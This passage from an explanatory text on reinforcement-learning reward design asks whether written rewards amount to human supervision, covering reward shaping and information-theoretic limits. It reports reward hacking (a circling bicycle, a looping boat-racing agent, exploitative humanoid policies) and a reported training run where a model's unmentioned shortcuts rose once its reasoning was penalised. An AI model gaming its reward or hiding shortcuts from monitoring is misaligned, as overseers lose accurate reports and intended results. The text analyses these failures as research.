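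When stewards call an agent too aggressive and an engineer rewrites the collision penalty, they are giving human feedback. Their opinion of the behaviour changes the training signal, and through it the policy, just as it would if a person pressed a button to score an attempt. Rewriting the penalty is slower and cruder, because the engineer has to guess which edit will have the desired effect, and the edit changes the score of every later episode, whereas a button press scores only one. Often training also restarts from nothing, so the correction shapes a new agent rather than the one that was judged. OpenAI Five was an exception. Its developers kept the same network through more than twenty modifications in ten months, and changes to the reward structure were among the reasons for them.

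It seems right to call an edit to a reward function human feedback if it is a response to behaviour that somebody disliked. This also answers those who object to the critics' argument on the grounds that designers have never seen the behaviour they are supposedly judging. In these projects, the designers had seen it by the time they wrote the last draft of the reward, though they may not have when they wrote the first.

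Designers sometimes edit a reward function for numerical reasons. At Le Mans, they removed the square from the off-course penalty partly because the values became too large at high speed. Revising a reward in response to an agent's behavior can also make little difference. OpenAI's team noticed that its five heroes tended to stay together in one part of the map, and added a penalty of 0.15 per second to break the habit. A later comparison suggested that the penalty may have been unnecessary.

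### Thirty experts and four numbers

Booth and colleagues tested how well experts write reward functions by giving 30 of them a very small problem. The participants came from four US research universities, most were doctoral students, and each had an hour. The task takes place on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, it can eat only if it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty on each step. The aim is to maximize the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent isn't hungry.

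The reward consisted of only four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not hungry and thirsty or not thirsty. Participants also chose the algorithm and its settings. They earned $40, plus $10 if their agent finished in the top ten.

A reward of 1 when fed and 0 when hungry would have been correct, and all the available algorithms could learn from it. But 97% of the participants added rewards for intermediate states, and on average they tried about four reward functions each. Booth and colleagues computed the best possible policy for each submitted reward and measured how well it did at the real task. With food and water in adjacent corners, 83% of the rewards led to the right behaviour. With the two as far apart as possible, only 47% did. For the other 53%, the best policy was wrong in at least one layout, so even a perfect learner would have failed.

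One participant gave 1 for being fed and not thirsty, −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, and −0.35 for being fed but thirsty. This ranking of the four states sounds sensible, but it lets an agent collect 0.3 on every step, about 60 in a run, by staying at the water and drinking. If the food is nine steps away, the agent has less than a 40% chance of reaching it before getting thirsty, and when it fails it loses 1 for every step back to the water, so the best policy is to drink until time runs out.

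Most of the experts (83%) judged how good each state was, much as a teacher marks answers. Those judgements may have been reasonable, but the algorithm adds up rewards over time, which only 30% of the experts mentioned.

Revising a reward can also tailor it too closely to the learner on which it is tuned, which Booth and colleagues call overfitting. Of 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easiest layout, 15 had already tried one that did much better than their final choice with some standard algorithm. In a separate experiment, Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well agents learned from them, first with a discount factor of 0.99 and then with 0.8. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07. In another comparison, one reward produced a score of 232,055 with one deep RL algorithm and 107 with another.

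A reward revised in this loop contains information about the algorithm as well as the task. People supply all of this information, but only part of it is judgement about the task, and supervision by source depends on that part. The experiments used a single toy problem, which limits how far the percentages generalise. Still, it is hard to see why experts would do better with twenty terms than with four.

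### Rewards under which a crash beats staying parked

Knox and colleagues examined published rewards for automated driving. They reviewed 19 papers and studied ten in detail, often after writing to the researchers for missing information. Only one of the ten had fully described its reward, discount factor, stopping rules and time step.

"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" examines ten published reward functions for driving. Its simplest check compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Presumably everyone prefers the second outcome. The two scores could be calculated for nine of the ten reward functions, and seven of those nine gave the crash the higher score.

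A designer can easily write such a reward by accident. Suppose the designer gives 1 point for each percent of the route completed and takes off 10 for a collision. A crash halfway then scores 40, and a parked car scores 0. A penalty of 150 would put the crash at −100, which passes the check. But a car that completes half its trips and crashes halfway through the rest would average 0, the same as a parked car. On a 10-kilometre route, that is one crash every 15 kilometres. To move the break-even point to one crash per million kilometres, the designer would need a penalty of about 10 million.

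Knox and colleagues calculated this break-even point for the nine rewards. None required safer driving than their rough estimate for a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17. The strictest would have accepted a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as that. (One of the nine was for a racing video game, where real-world safety isn't the standard.)

One defence of low crash penalties is that an agent that is just starting to learn crashes constantly, and if each crash carries a penalty in the millions, it may learn that the safest policy is never to move. Knox and colleagues answer that a designer could start with a small penalty and raise it as the driving improves, while keeping a separate record of how bad a crash really is.

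None of these researchers wanted drunk driving, so a collision weight in such a reward is probably a compromise between what its designer wanted and what the algorithm could learn from. A reader can't separate the two from the number alone. In most of the papers whose rewards included advice on how to drive, the researchers also judged the finished policies by a measure other than the reward. That measure reflected their real opinion of good driving, but it could affect what the algorithm learned only when somebody edited the reward.

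### Reward hacking

In **reward hacking**, a learner earns a high reward through behaviour that the designer did not want. More exactly, the designer prefers one way of behaving, but another has the higher return. Knox and colleagues dislike the term because it blames the learner for correctly optimising a flawed reward function.

In a classic case from 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a distant goal. They rewarded it for moving towards the goal but did not penalise it for moving away, so it rode in circles. If every metre of approach earns 1 and every metre of retreat loses nothing, a circle 30 metres across earns about 30 per lap for as long as the rider keeps going, while riding straight to a goal 1,000 metres away earns 1,000 once. With an equal penalty for retreating, each lap would earn 0. Wurman and colleagues made Gran Turismo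 Sophy's passing term symmetric in this way, partly so that the agent could not gain reward by dropping back and passing the same car again.

In 2016, OpenAI researchers trained an agent on a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, crashing and catching fire but scoring about 20% above the human average. The game's designers had intended the points for players who also wanted to win the race, but the researchers used them as the agent's entire reward.

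Current systems do this too. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports on a set of practice tasks for a simulated humanoid robot. Nine of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the reward that came with the walking and crawling tasks, and the paper's two raters, both authors, judged all nine unnatural. To check whether training was to blame, the team also wrote two simple scripts, which hop facing backwards or rock in place. The scripts earned a comparable reward without any learning, so the fault must lie in the reward. In another task, a robot meant to scratch a patient's itch scored well while at one point pressing on the simulated arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

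*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

In 2014 Daniel Dewey argued that designing rewards that produce the desired behaviour becomes more important and more difficult as reinforcement learning systems become more general and autonomous. He called this the reward engineering principle. The walker fits the principle, since its few possible movements leave limited room for surprises. A system that can act in more ways also has more ways to score well that its designer never considered.

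### Whose failure is it?

Reward hacking could support either side of the argument about supervision. One side can say that the designer of the bicycle's reward had lost control and so wasn't supervising. The other can reply that the bicycle did exactly what the reward encouraged, and that a person had written the reward.

The first argument would also imply that a network trained on bad labels learned without supervision. Suppose the surveyor with the 500 floor plans had held the meter upside down and marked the worst spots. A network trained on those marks would recommend the worst spots, but its learning would still be supervised because it learned from the surveyor's labels. The same reasoning applies to a faulty reward. Supervision by source depends only on whether the designer wrote the signal, not on how well the designer controls the result.

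But the reply is weaker than it looks, because a learner will exploit a loophole in any number it is trained to increase, whatever produced it. The circling shows that the bicycle depended on its reward, but we know that the reward came from a person only because we know who wrote it. The repairs are better evidence for the critics, since somebody had to decide that circling was wrong before anyone could change the reward to stop it.

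The failures do weaken a stronger claim, that a reward function contains its designer's judgement of the behaviour it scores, because a person can write the entire function and still misstate what they want. In more than half of Booth and colleagues' submissions, and in seven of the nine driving rewards that Knox and colleagues could check, the function ranked behaviour in a way its designer would presumably have rejected. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) suggest treating a written reward as an observation about what the designer wants, made with particular training situations in mind. Booth and colleagues say their results support this view, because many of their experts' rewards worked when food and water were close together and failed when they were far apart.

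## How a reward can come to contain the answer

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook, which Booth and colleagues quote, advises designers to use the reward to convey what they want achieved, not how to achieve it. Few designers follow this advice. OpenAI Five's reward, for example, included terms for towers and gold as well as for winning. Such extra terms give the learner some of the designer's own knowledge of how to do the task, and a designer who knows enough can put the whole solution into the reward.

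### From a success signal to an answer key

Suppose the phone robot works in a corridor with a window at one end, a wall at the other and four cells in between, numbered 1 to 4 from the window. The robot moves one cell at a time, towards the window or away from it. A move into the wall leaves it where it is, and the run ends when it enters the window.

The simplest reward is 1 for entering the window and 0 for everything else. The designer only needs to recognise success to write it. A robot that starts in cell 4 and moves at random takes 20 moves on average to get its first reward, and that reward doesn't show which moves helped.

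At the other extreme, the reward is 1 when the robot makes the correct move for its cell and 0 otherwise. The scoring code has to contain the correct move for every cell, which is a label in another form, although the robot only finds out whether its own move matched. A 0 reveals the correct move if there are only two possible moves, but rules out just one if there are a hundred.

Most rewards fall somewhere between these extremes. Laud and DeJong (2003), in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, measure where a reward falls by its "reward horizon", which is roughly the number of decisions a learner must look ahead before the feedback shows which first move is best. It can range from one step to the whole task. In the corridor, the reward horizon is 4 for the bare success signal, because no sequence of three moves from cell 4 earns anything, and 1 for the answer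 key.

Laud and DeJong proved that a simple algorithm, which samples every policy within the horizon, needs an amount of experience that grows exponentially with the horizon but doesn't depend on the total number of states. In the corridor, a horizon of four moves allows 16 possible sequences, while a horizon of one move allows only 2. On their account, a designer who adds intermediate rewards artificially shortens the horizon, using prior knowledge about which decisions are better.

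### Advice that leaves the goal alone

Adding intermediate rewards to guide the learner is called **reward shaping**, and it can easily change which policy is best. *Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a football-playing agent rewarded for touching the ball. It might learn to touch the ball, move off and touch it again, instead of trying to win. The bicycle that rode in circles had the same kind of reward.

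In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a form of shaping that avoids the problem. The designer assigns every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. Each move from s to a new state s′ then earns an extra reward of

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 1, the potential works like height on a hill: the learner earns points by climbing and loses the same number on the way down.

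*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of slides on the 1999 paper, illustrates this with a bicycle on a short track. Every move has a reward of −1, and reaching the goal has a reward of 100. If the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each forward move, going forward earns 2 and going back earns −1. The rider gains 1 from each round trip and does better to repeat it forever than to finish. If the bonus is instead the change in potential between positions, with potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the track, going forward still earns 2 but going back earns −4. A round trip then earns −2, the same as with no bonus.

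The theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell states that a policy is optimal with the extra reward F if and only if it is optimal without it. To see why, take a run that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to sₙ. The extra rewards, discounted in the usual way, add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so these cancel. The same happens at every later state except the last, which leaves

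γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

If the run goes on forever, the first term shrinks to 0 as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. If the run ends at a goal, the designer can make the first term 0 by giving the goal a potential of 0. In both cases the new return equals the old return minus Φ(s₀). The learner doesn't choose its starting state, so every policy's return changes by the same amount and the ranking stays the same.

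*Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* (Zou, Ren and colleagues, 2019) states a stronger version of the theorem, in which the condition is necessary as well as sufficient. An extra reward that depends only on the state, the action and the next state must take this form to be safe in every task.

In practice, many runs end when time runs out rather than at a goal, and the proof does not cover them. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues, 2024) explains that in such runs the leftover term γⁿΦ(sₙ) depends on where the learner is at the end. Suppose a designer gives cell 1 a potential of 100 and everything else 0, and stops each run after ten moves. A robot that is in cell 1 when time runs out collects 0.9¹⁰ × 100, or about 35, while entering the window earns at most 1. Counting the potential of the last state as 0, whichever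 state it is, fixes this.

The theorem also doesn't promise faster learning. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011) considers learners that keep a table with an estimated return for every action in every state. It proves that shaping their reward with Φ has the same effect as leaving the reward alone and adding Φ(s) to the starting estimates. Given the same experience, both learners make identical updates, and under almost all the usual rules for choosing actions they also behave identically. A potential is therefore the designer's first guess at the values to be learned, and a poor guess can make learning very slow. Canonaco and colleagues show that in policy-gradient methods the potential acts as a baseline, the quantity that practical algorithms subtract to reduce noise.

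Wiewiora's result makes it harder to judge supervision by reading the reward function. A designer could move all the advice from the reward into the learner's starting estimates. The reward would then signal only success, even though the designer had supplied just as much knowledge.

### When the potential is the solution

Ng, Harada and Russell pointed out that one potential makes learning especially easy: the optimal value function V*, which gives the return from each state under the best policy. In the corridor with γ = 0.9, a robot d moves from the window earns its reward of 1 on the d-th move, so V*(d) = 0.9ᵈ⁻¹. The window itself has a value of 0 because the run is over. Using these values as potentials gives the following rewards:

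| Cell | Value | Reward for moving towards the window | Reward for moving away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.171 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0 | −0.154 |
| 4 | 0.729 | 0 | −0.073 (into the wall) |

For example, entering the window from cell 1 earns the original reward of 1, plus 0.9 × 0 for the window's potential, minus 1 for cell 1's potential, for a total of 0. Moving from cell 1 back to cell 2 earns 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 1 = −0.19.

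Every correct move now scores 0 and every wrong one scores less, so the reward immediately marks each move as right or wrong. The robot could ignore future rewards, by setting γ to 0 in its own calculations, and still learn the right policy. With the original reward, a robot that ignored future rewards could tell the two moves apart only in cell 1.

Zou and colleagues prove that this holds in general. With V* as the potential, the expected reward for an action is the best return available after taking it minus the best return available from the state. This difference, called the optimal advantage, is 0 for an optimal action and negative for any other. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) calls a reward of this kind "highly shaped" because the learner can act optimally using the immediate reward alone. It then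 wastes computation to search for a policy with a high long-run return, which is most of what a reinforcement learning algorithm does.

But the designer had to know the solution to write this reward. Finding V* for the corridor means working out the shortest route from every cell, and anyone who has done that can simply steer the robot. In chess, V* would give the result of every position under perfect play, which nobody knows. The bare reward for chess is much easier to write. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) gives it as 1 for a winning position, −1 for a losing one and 0 for every other.

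V* tells a designer how good every state is, but the designer might still not know which action leads to which state. The scoring code can score each move anyway, because it only needs the states before and after the move, and the learner finds out where the actions lead by trying them. But in the corridor, as in chess, anyone who knows the rules knows where each move leads.

The exact numbers in an answer key also matter. If a correct move earned 1 and a wrong one 0, the robot would never finish. Entering the window from cell 1 earns 1 and ends the run. Repeatedly stepping back to cell 2 and returning earns 0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ and so on, which comes to about 4.74. The robot therefore earns more by delaying, even though the key has the right answer for every cell. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, so that correct moves earn 0 and wrong ones −1, the robot no longer gains by delaying.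 Knox and colleagues prove that, in general, always taking the action with the highest immediate reward is optimal when the best reward available in every state is exactly 0.

A designer who only estimates these marks can easily break the rule. If the best move scores slightly above 0 in a few states, the agent may again gain reward by going round a loop. Errors in a potential are less dangerous, because the potentials cancel when summed, so the best policy stays the same however wrong they are.

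### What a rough estimate saves

Designers rarely know V*, but they often have some idea of it. In *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) asked how much such an idea can reduce the practice an agent needs. They assume that the designer supplies an estimate Ṽ of each state's value, and that the true value is never more than β times the estimate, where β is at least 1. The closer β is to 1, the less Ṽ can underestimate the true value.

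They start from UCBVI, an algorithm that explores by adding a bonus to the estimated return of actions it has seldom tried. Their version scales the bonus by Ṽ, so that the learner spends less effort on states the designer considers poor. It also caps the learner's estimate of each state's value at βṼ, which lets the learner abandon some routes early. Suppose the best route from a junction is worth 1, and the designer rates the cell to the right at 0.4. If β is 1.5, the learner's estimate for that cell can't exceed 0.6, so after a few visits it stops turning right and no longer visits any cell it can reach only that way. If β is 3, the cap is 1.2, which is more than the best route is worth, so the cap can't rule out anything on that side.

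Gupta and colleagues prove a limit on **regret**, the total shortfall from the best policy over all T runs. For the ordinary algorithm, the limit's leading term grows with √(SAT), where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. With the designer's estimate, S includes only the states that the estimate can't rule out. The limit on the average shortfall per run is about √(SA/T), apart from factors for the length of a run and the quality of the estimate. An estimate that rules out half the states therefore roughly halves the number of runs needed to reach a given standard. In their example, the learner starts in the middle of a maze and the goal is on one side. Without help, the learner has to explore both sides.

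They also ran simulations in small mazes. The estimate helped a great deal in a corridor that led both ways from the start, where half the cells were irrelevant, but much less in a corridor that led only one way. They made the estimates by multiplying the true values by random factors, so the simulated designer always started with the solution and then lost some accuracy. Small errors made little difference, but large ones slowed learning, especially in the corridors, where few paths lead to the goal.

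This theorem supports the idea that a designer's knowledge can replace practice, but it covers a narrower case than its title suggests. It applies to an algorithm that uses a table of states instead of a neural network, and the estimate enters through the bonus and the cap, not through the term F. It also gives only an upper limit on regret, so it doesn't show that a learner without the estimate must do badly. Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022) start instead from a known behaviour and look for the rewards that teach it fastest. They recommend making the best action stand out from the others and shortening the horizon, which both move a reward towards the answer key.

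### Paying for the means

A state can be valuable because it is good in itself or because it leads to something good. The reward is supposed to cover only the first, while V* includes both. Potential-based shaping can use V* safely because it rewards changes in value, adding reward when the learner moves to a better state and subtracting it when the learner goes back. A designer who instead adds some of a state's value to its reward on every visit loses this safeguard.

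*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows how bad this can be with an example of three states. In the ordinary state, the reward is 0. The learner can try to move from there to a halfway state, but each attempt succeeds only with a small probability ε. In the halfway state, the reward is −1 per step, and the learner can stay there indefinitely or move to the goal. Reaching the goal gives a large reward M, and the learner then returns to the ordinary state.

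If M = 100 and ε = 1/100, a full circuit lasts 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step, which is the best possible. A designer who regards the halfway state as progress might give it a reward of 5 instead of −1. Under this faulty reward, the circuit earns about 1.03 per step, but staying halfway earns 5 per step. The learner therefore stays there forever and earns −1 per step by the true reward, the worst possible result.

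The mistake can be much smaller than that. With these numbers, a reward made of 97% true reward and 3% value already makes staying halfway the best policy. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed share of value in the mix, however small, the same happens once M is large enough and ε small enough. They identify two conditions that make a task vulnerable: the learner can't return often to high-reward states, and it can easily remain in states that are valuable only as a means.

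The theorem covers only this example, and Marklund and colleagues are mainly concerned with rewards that a network learns from people's choices. They describe an agent trained on such a reward for the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key, but the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Hand-written rewards can fail in the same way. One expert in Booth and colleagues' study rewarded quenching thirst, which was only a means to eating, and under that reward the best policy could be to drink until time ran out.

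Designers who make this mistake often know a lot about the task. The expert was right that drinking helps, just as a chess teacher is right that a player should protect the queen. A reward can therefore contain correct knowledge about how to succeed and still lead the learner to fail, if the designer presents that knowledge as part of the goal.

### How much did the designer have to know?

One way to place a reward between the two extremes is to count the situations in which the immediate reward alone identifies the best action. In the corridor, the success signal by itself does this in only one of the four cells, the one next to the window. With V* as the potential, the reward does it in all four. If the designer knew the values of only cells 1 and 2 and gave the others a potential of 0, the reward would identify the best action in three cells. The robot would still have to discover that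 it should leave cell 4.

A reward can reveal the best action even when its designer didn't know it, so this count should include only the situations in which the designer had to work out the better action in advance. When the phone robot's only task was to choose where to stop, the signal meter scored every spot immediately. The readings were enough to find the best spot, but the robot's builders had no idea where it was, so the count for the signal meter is zero. For the corridor with V*, it is four out of four.

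A reward can contain the answers even if the designer doesn't write them out one by one. In one test in the 1999 paper, which Klassen describes, a learner crosses an open grid in which each move goes the intended way only about 80% of the time. The potential is minus the number of steps to the goal, divided by 0.8. This takes one line of code, but it favors the right move almost everywhere, because heading for the goal is nearly the whole solution to an open grid. In a maze, the same line would lead the learner toward some dead ends, which it would have to learn to avoid through practice.

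In large tasks nobody can list every situation, let alone the best action in each. Designers can still roughly estimate how much of the answer a reward contains by training a learner that considers only the immediate reward and seeing how well it performs. They can also remove the reward terms that guide the learner and measure how much more practice it needs, as OpenAI did for Dota 2. Neither test detects knowledge that the designer put into the learner's starting estimates, so designers have to check those separately.

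The reward for winning at chess scores very low on this measure. It identifies the best move only when a player can win immediately, and a beginner who knows the rules could write it. That beginner still sets the program's goal, so the training is supervised by source, but the program has to learn nearly everything about how to play well on its own.

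## How much information a reward carries and who supplied it

A chess program that trains on results alone may play millions of games, and it gets a win, a loss or a draw from each one. The beginner who wrote its reward supplied perhaps a single line of code. The information the program receives per game and the information the beginner supplied are separate quantities. They are easy to confuse because both are measured in bits, but they bear on different senses of "supervised".

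### What a single trial can reveal

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. More generally, an event that the learner expected with probability p carries −log₂ p bits when it happens, so a 1-in-8 event carries 3 bits.

Suppose a robot has to open a lock with a five-digit code and has no idea which of the 100,000 codes is right. In supervised learning somebody gives it the code, which carries log₂ 100,000, or about 16.6 bits. In reinforcement learning the robot tries a code and finds out only whether the lock opened. A success also carries 16.6 bits, but it happens once in 100,000 attempts. A failure carries only 0.000014 bits, because the robot was almost certain to fail. The average over both outcomes is the binary entropy of p, the chance of being right:

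H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

For the lock this comes to about 0.00018 bits per attempt, roughly 92,000 times less than the label gives. The gap narrows as the learner improves:

| Chance of being right | Bits from a label | Average bits from a pass-or-fail reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 | 0.00018 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10.0 | 0.011 |
| 1 in 10 | 3.3 | 0.47 |
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 in 10 | 0.15 | 0.47 |

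A pass-or-fail reward carries the most information when the learner succeeds half the time. This is probably one reason programs learn games well by playing against themselves, since a learner wins about as often as it loses against a copy of itself.

A reward shouldn't carry more information than the correct answer, but it appears to in the last row because the two columns measure different things. The label column counts only the case in which the answer with probability p turns out to be correct, while the reward column averages over success and failure. A fair comparison averages both columns, and its result depends on which other answers are possible.

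Suppose the robot is 90% sure of one code. If only one other code is possible, a failure reveals the right one, and the label and the reward both carry 0.47 bits on average. If ten other codes share the remaining 10% equally, the reward still carries 0.47 bits but the label carries 0.80. In general:

average bits from a label = H(p) + (1 − p) × (bits still missing after a failure)

So the reward never carries more information than the label, and it carries less whenever a failure leaves more than one code possible. The two therefore tie at a 1 in 2 chance of success only if there are just two possible codes. If the robot puts half its belief on one code and spreads the other half evenly over 1,000 others, a label carries about 6 bits, while the reward for trying the first code still carries 1.

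Evaluative feedback usually carries less information than instructive feedback, but when there are only two possible answers, both carry the same amount. Feedback with few bits is therefore typical of reinforcement learning but can't be used to define it.

*Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, a post on a personal blog, demonstrates the gap with a small experiment. A network had to memorise one number between 1 and N. With the number as a label, it needed 2 episodes at every size. With a right-or-wrong reward, it needed 19 episodes for N = 10, 129 for N = 100 and 599 for N = 500. A reward based on how close the guess was carries more information per trial, but with it the network took 7,004 episodes for N = 10 and hadn't finished after 10,000 at the larger sizes. The blogger attributes this to reward hacking, because near misses earned partial credit. Whatever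 the cause, the number of bits in a reward is only an upper limit on what the learner can get from it.

### One verdict on thousands of words

The robot gets feedback on its code after a single action, whereas a language model working on a hard maths problem may write thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) before a program checks its final answer.

In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early years, described learning from a final reward to Dwarkesh Patel as "sucking supervision through a straw". In his example, a model makes a hundred attempts at a problem and three reach the right answer. Training then makes every token in those three attempts more likely, including the wrong turns. Karpathy called this "terrible", but said the earlier method of imitating people was much worse. He added that reinforcement learning can find solutions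 no person would have thought of. His phrase implies that the final reward is a form of supervision, although it contains no worked solution.

The philosopher Toby Ord estimated how much information models receive in training in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). In next-word prediction, each token can carry up to about 16 bits at the start of training and about 3 bits once the model predicts text well. In reinforcement learning on problems that take more than 10,000 tokens to solve, a pass-or-fail reward gives less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens. For tasks that would take a person an hour or two, Ord guesses that an attempt might use a million tokens, and the reward would still carry at most 1 bit.

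Ord points out that these figures are also upper limits, since a model may not absorb all the available information. Designers can raise the limits by giving partial credit. Some of the information in ordinary text is also nearly worthless, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. Ord's best guess, which was not backed by measurement, is that reinforcement learning still succeeds because it teaches narrow skills in depth, and that the shortage of bits limits its breadth.

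One update can change billions of parameters and still carry at most one bit of information about the correct answer. The update multiplies a direction by a number. The direction comes from the learner's own attempt, which it made before it knew whether the answer was right. Only the number depends on the correct answer, so the update can't contain more information about that answer than the number does.

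*LoRA Without Regret*, a report from the AI company Thinking Machines, draws a prediction from this reasoning. LoRA is a method that freezes a network's parameters and trains a small add-on instead. If reinforcement learning delivers few bits, a very small add-on should have room for all of them. In one experiment, a model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 maths problems, which supplied at most 320,000 bits. The smallest add-on for that model, with 3 million parameters, learned as well as the full network did, whereas small add-ons fell behind in supervised training on large data sets. By the same count, the 5.3 million attempts used to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero supplied at most 5.3 million bits, or about two-thirds of a megabyte.

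Even one bit per attempt is an overestimate when a problem has only one correct answer. If 32 attempts give 32 different answers, at most one is right, so there are 33 possible outcomes. The rewards for the whole group therefore carry at most log₂ 33, or about 5 bits.

These limits come from giving one pass-or-fail reward at the end of an attempt, not from reinforcement learning itself. A designer who scores every step can supply up to one bit per step with a pass-or-fail mark, and more with a finer scale. OpenAI Five's reward for gold, health and towers provided more information in this way.

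### Why a few bits can be enough

Reinforcement learning often produces large gains in language models within a few hundred updates, even though rewards carry few bits per token. The usual explanation is that those few bits are relevant to the task. A model that imitates a worked solution has to fit every token, including the author's phrasing, and most of that has no effect on whether the answer is right. A reward depends only on success, so over many attempts the updates that favor useful features add up, while those that favor irrelevant ones cancel out.

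Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this explanation in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They trained a model with about 7.6 billion parameters on school maths problems but let training adjust only 13 numbers of 16 bits each, so everything the model learned had to fit into 208 bits. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy from 76% to 91%, while supervised training on worked solutions, using the same 13 numbers, raised it to only 83%.

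This result is weak evidence that 208 bits can teach arithmetic, because the same untrained model scored 88% in another evaluation that Morris and colleagues report. Part of the gain may have come from learning the expected format. They also suggest that Qwen, the model family they used, may already have been trained on similar problems. A small correction can improve the score a lot when the model can nearly do the task already. The robot with the five-digit lock starts without that ability, and it would need more than a million attempts to receive 208 bits at its initial rate.

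The correction can be small. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained a small maths model repeatedly on one problem. Its score on a test of 500 problems rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same as with 1,209 training problems. Another problem that worked well asks for the wind speed that puts a given pressure on a sail. Its answer key is "12.8", which is slightly wrong, since the exact value rounds to 12.7. Before training, the model already gave 12.8 in 6.3% of its attempts, so identifying it as the wanted answer would have supplied about 4 bits.

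The model attempted the sail problem 1,024 times per training step. Its average test score was still rising between step 100 and step 1,540, long after it had learned to answer 12.8 nearly every time. By step 1,540 it had received more than a million rewards, all based on the four-character answer that someone had typed into an answer key.

### How much the designer can put in

The sail problem suggests a general limit. The designer writes a reward function once, and evaluating it many times doesn't add to what the designer wrote.

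To make this exact, let W be what the designer wants, C the code of the reward function and θ the parameters of the trained policy. Suppose that whoever built everything else, including the simulator, the learning algorithm and the starting network, did so without knowing W. The designer's wishes can then affect the policy only through the code. The **data-processing inequality**, a basic theorem of information theory that Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, state in its general form, holds that processing data can't add information about where the data came from. Applied here, it gives

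I(W; θ) ≤ I(W; C) ≤ L

where I(A; B) is the number of bits that A and B reveal about each other, and L is the length of the code in bits.

Counting leads to the same result without the theorem. There are at most 2ᴸ different files of L bits. If everything else stays the same, including the random numbers used in training, each file leads to one trained policy, so the designer chooses among at most 2ᴸ policies. Running the chosen file a billion times doesn't increase that number. Fresh random numbers would change the policy, but they contain no information about what the designer wanted.

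OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) prints a hand-written reward for teaching a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip. The function has six lines and about 200 characters. At 8 bits per character, L is about 1,600 bits, though the true figure must be far lower because much of the text is standard programming syntax. OpenAI also trained a backflip without this function, by asking a person which of two video clips looked more like one. This took about 900 comparisons, which supply at most 900 bits, while the robot practised for the equivalent of 70 hours. Both methods need a similar number of bits from people, and that number is tiny compared with the amount of practice.

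*The Alignment Bottleneck* (2025) also models the human side of this process as a channel. Feedback is the end of a chain that runs from what people want, through their limited ability to judge, to what they report. On this view, the tightest limit on information may come before anyone writes code, and L is only an outer limit.

The bound is easy to over-interpret, because the number of bits in the designer's input doesn't measure its importance or the effort behind it. Swapping the rewards for the window and the lift in the corridor changes only one bit, but it reverses what the robot learns to do. OpenAI's team spent two hours on only six lines. A short reward may still contain the answer, as the one-line potential for the open grid did.

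The bound also doesn't limit how much knowledge a policy can contain. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, started with a short set of rules and ended with megabytes of parameters that encode openings, tactics and strategy. Taken literally, classical information theory implies that the rules already contained this knowledge, because an observer with unlimited computing power could have worked it out from them. Finzi and colleagues argue that this answer is unhelpful because real observers have limited computing power, and for them computation can create useful information.

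Finzi and colleagues illustrate this with rows of cells that are each either 0 or 1. A cell's next value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours, which allows eight combinations, so eight bits specify any rule. They trained language models to predict a row's state after 48 steps. Under one rule, the models soon learned all there was to learn. Under another, they made no progress because they could not distinguish the results from random ones. Under a third, they kept improving with more computing power. A person who picks the third rule contributes eight bits, but a network can keep learning the consequences of that rule for a very long time.

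The designer's few bits are therefore enough for supervision by source, but they can't account for AlphaZero's skill.

### Human input that bypasses the reward

The derivation assumed that nobody considered the designer's wishes when setting up the rest of the training. This is rarely true in real projects, and each choice made with those wishes in mind is another way for human judgement to enter the training.

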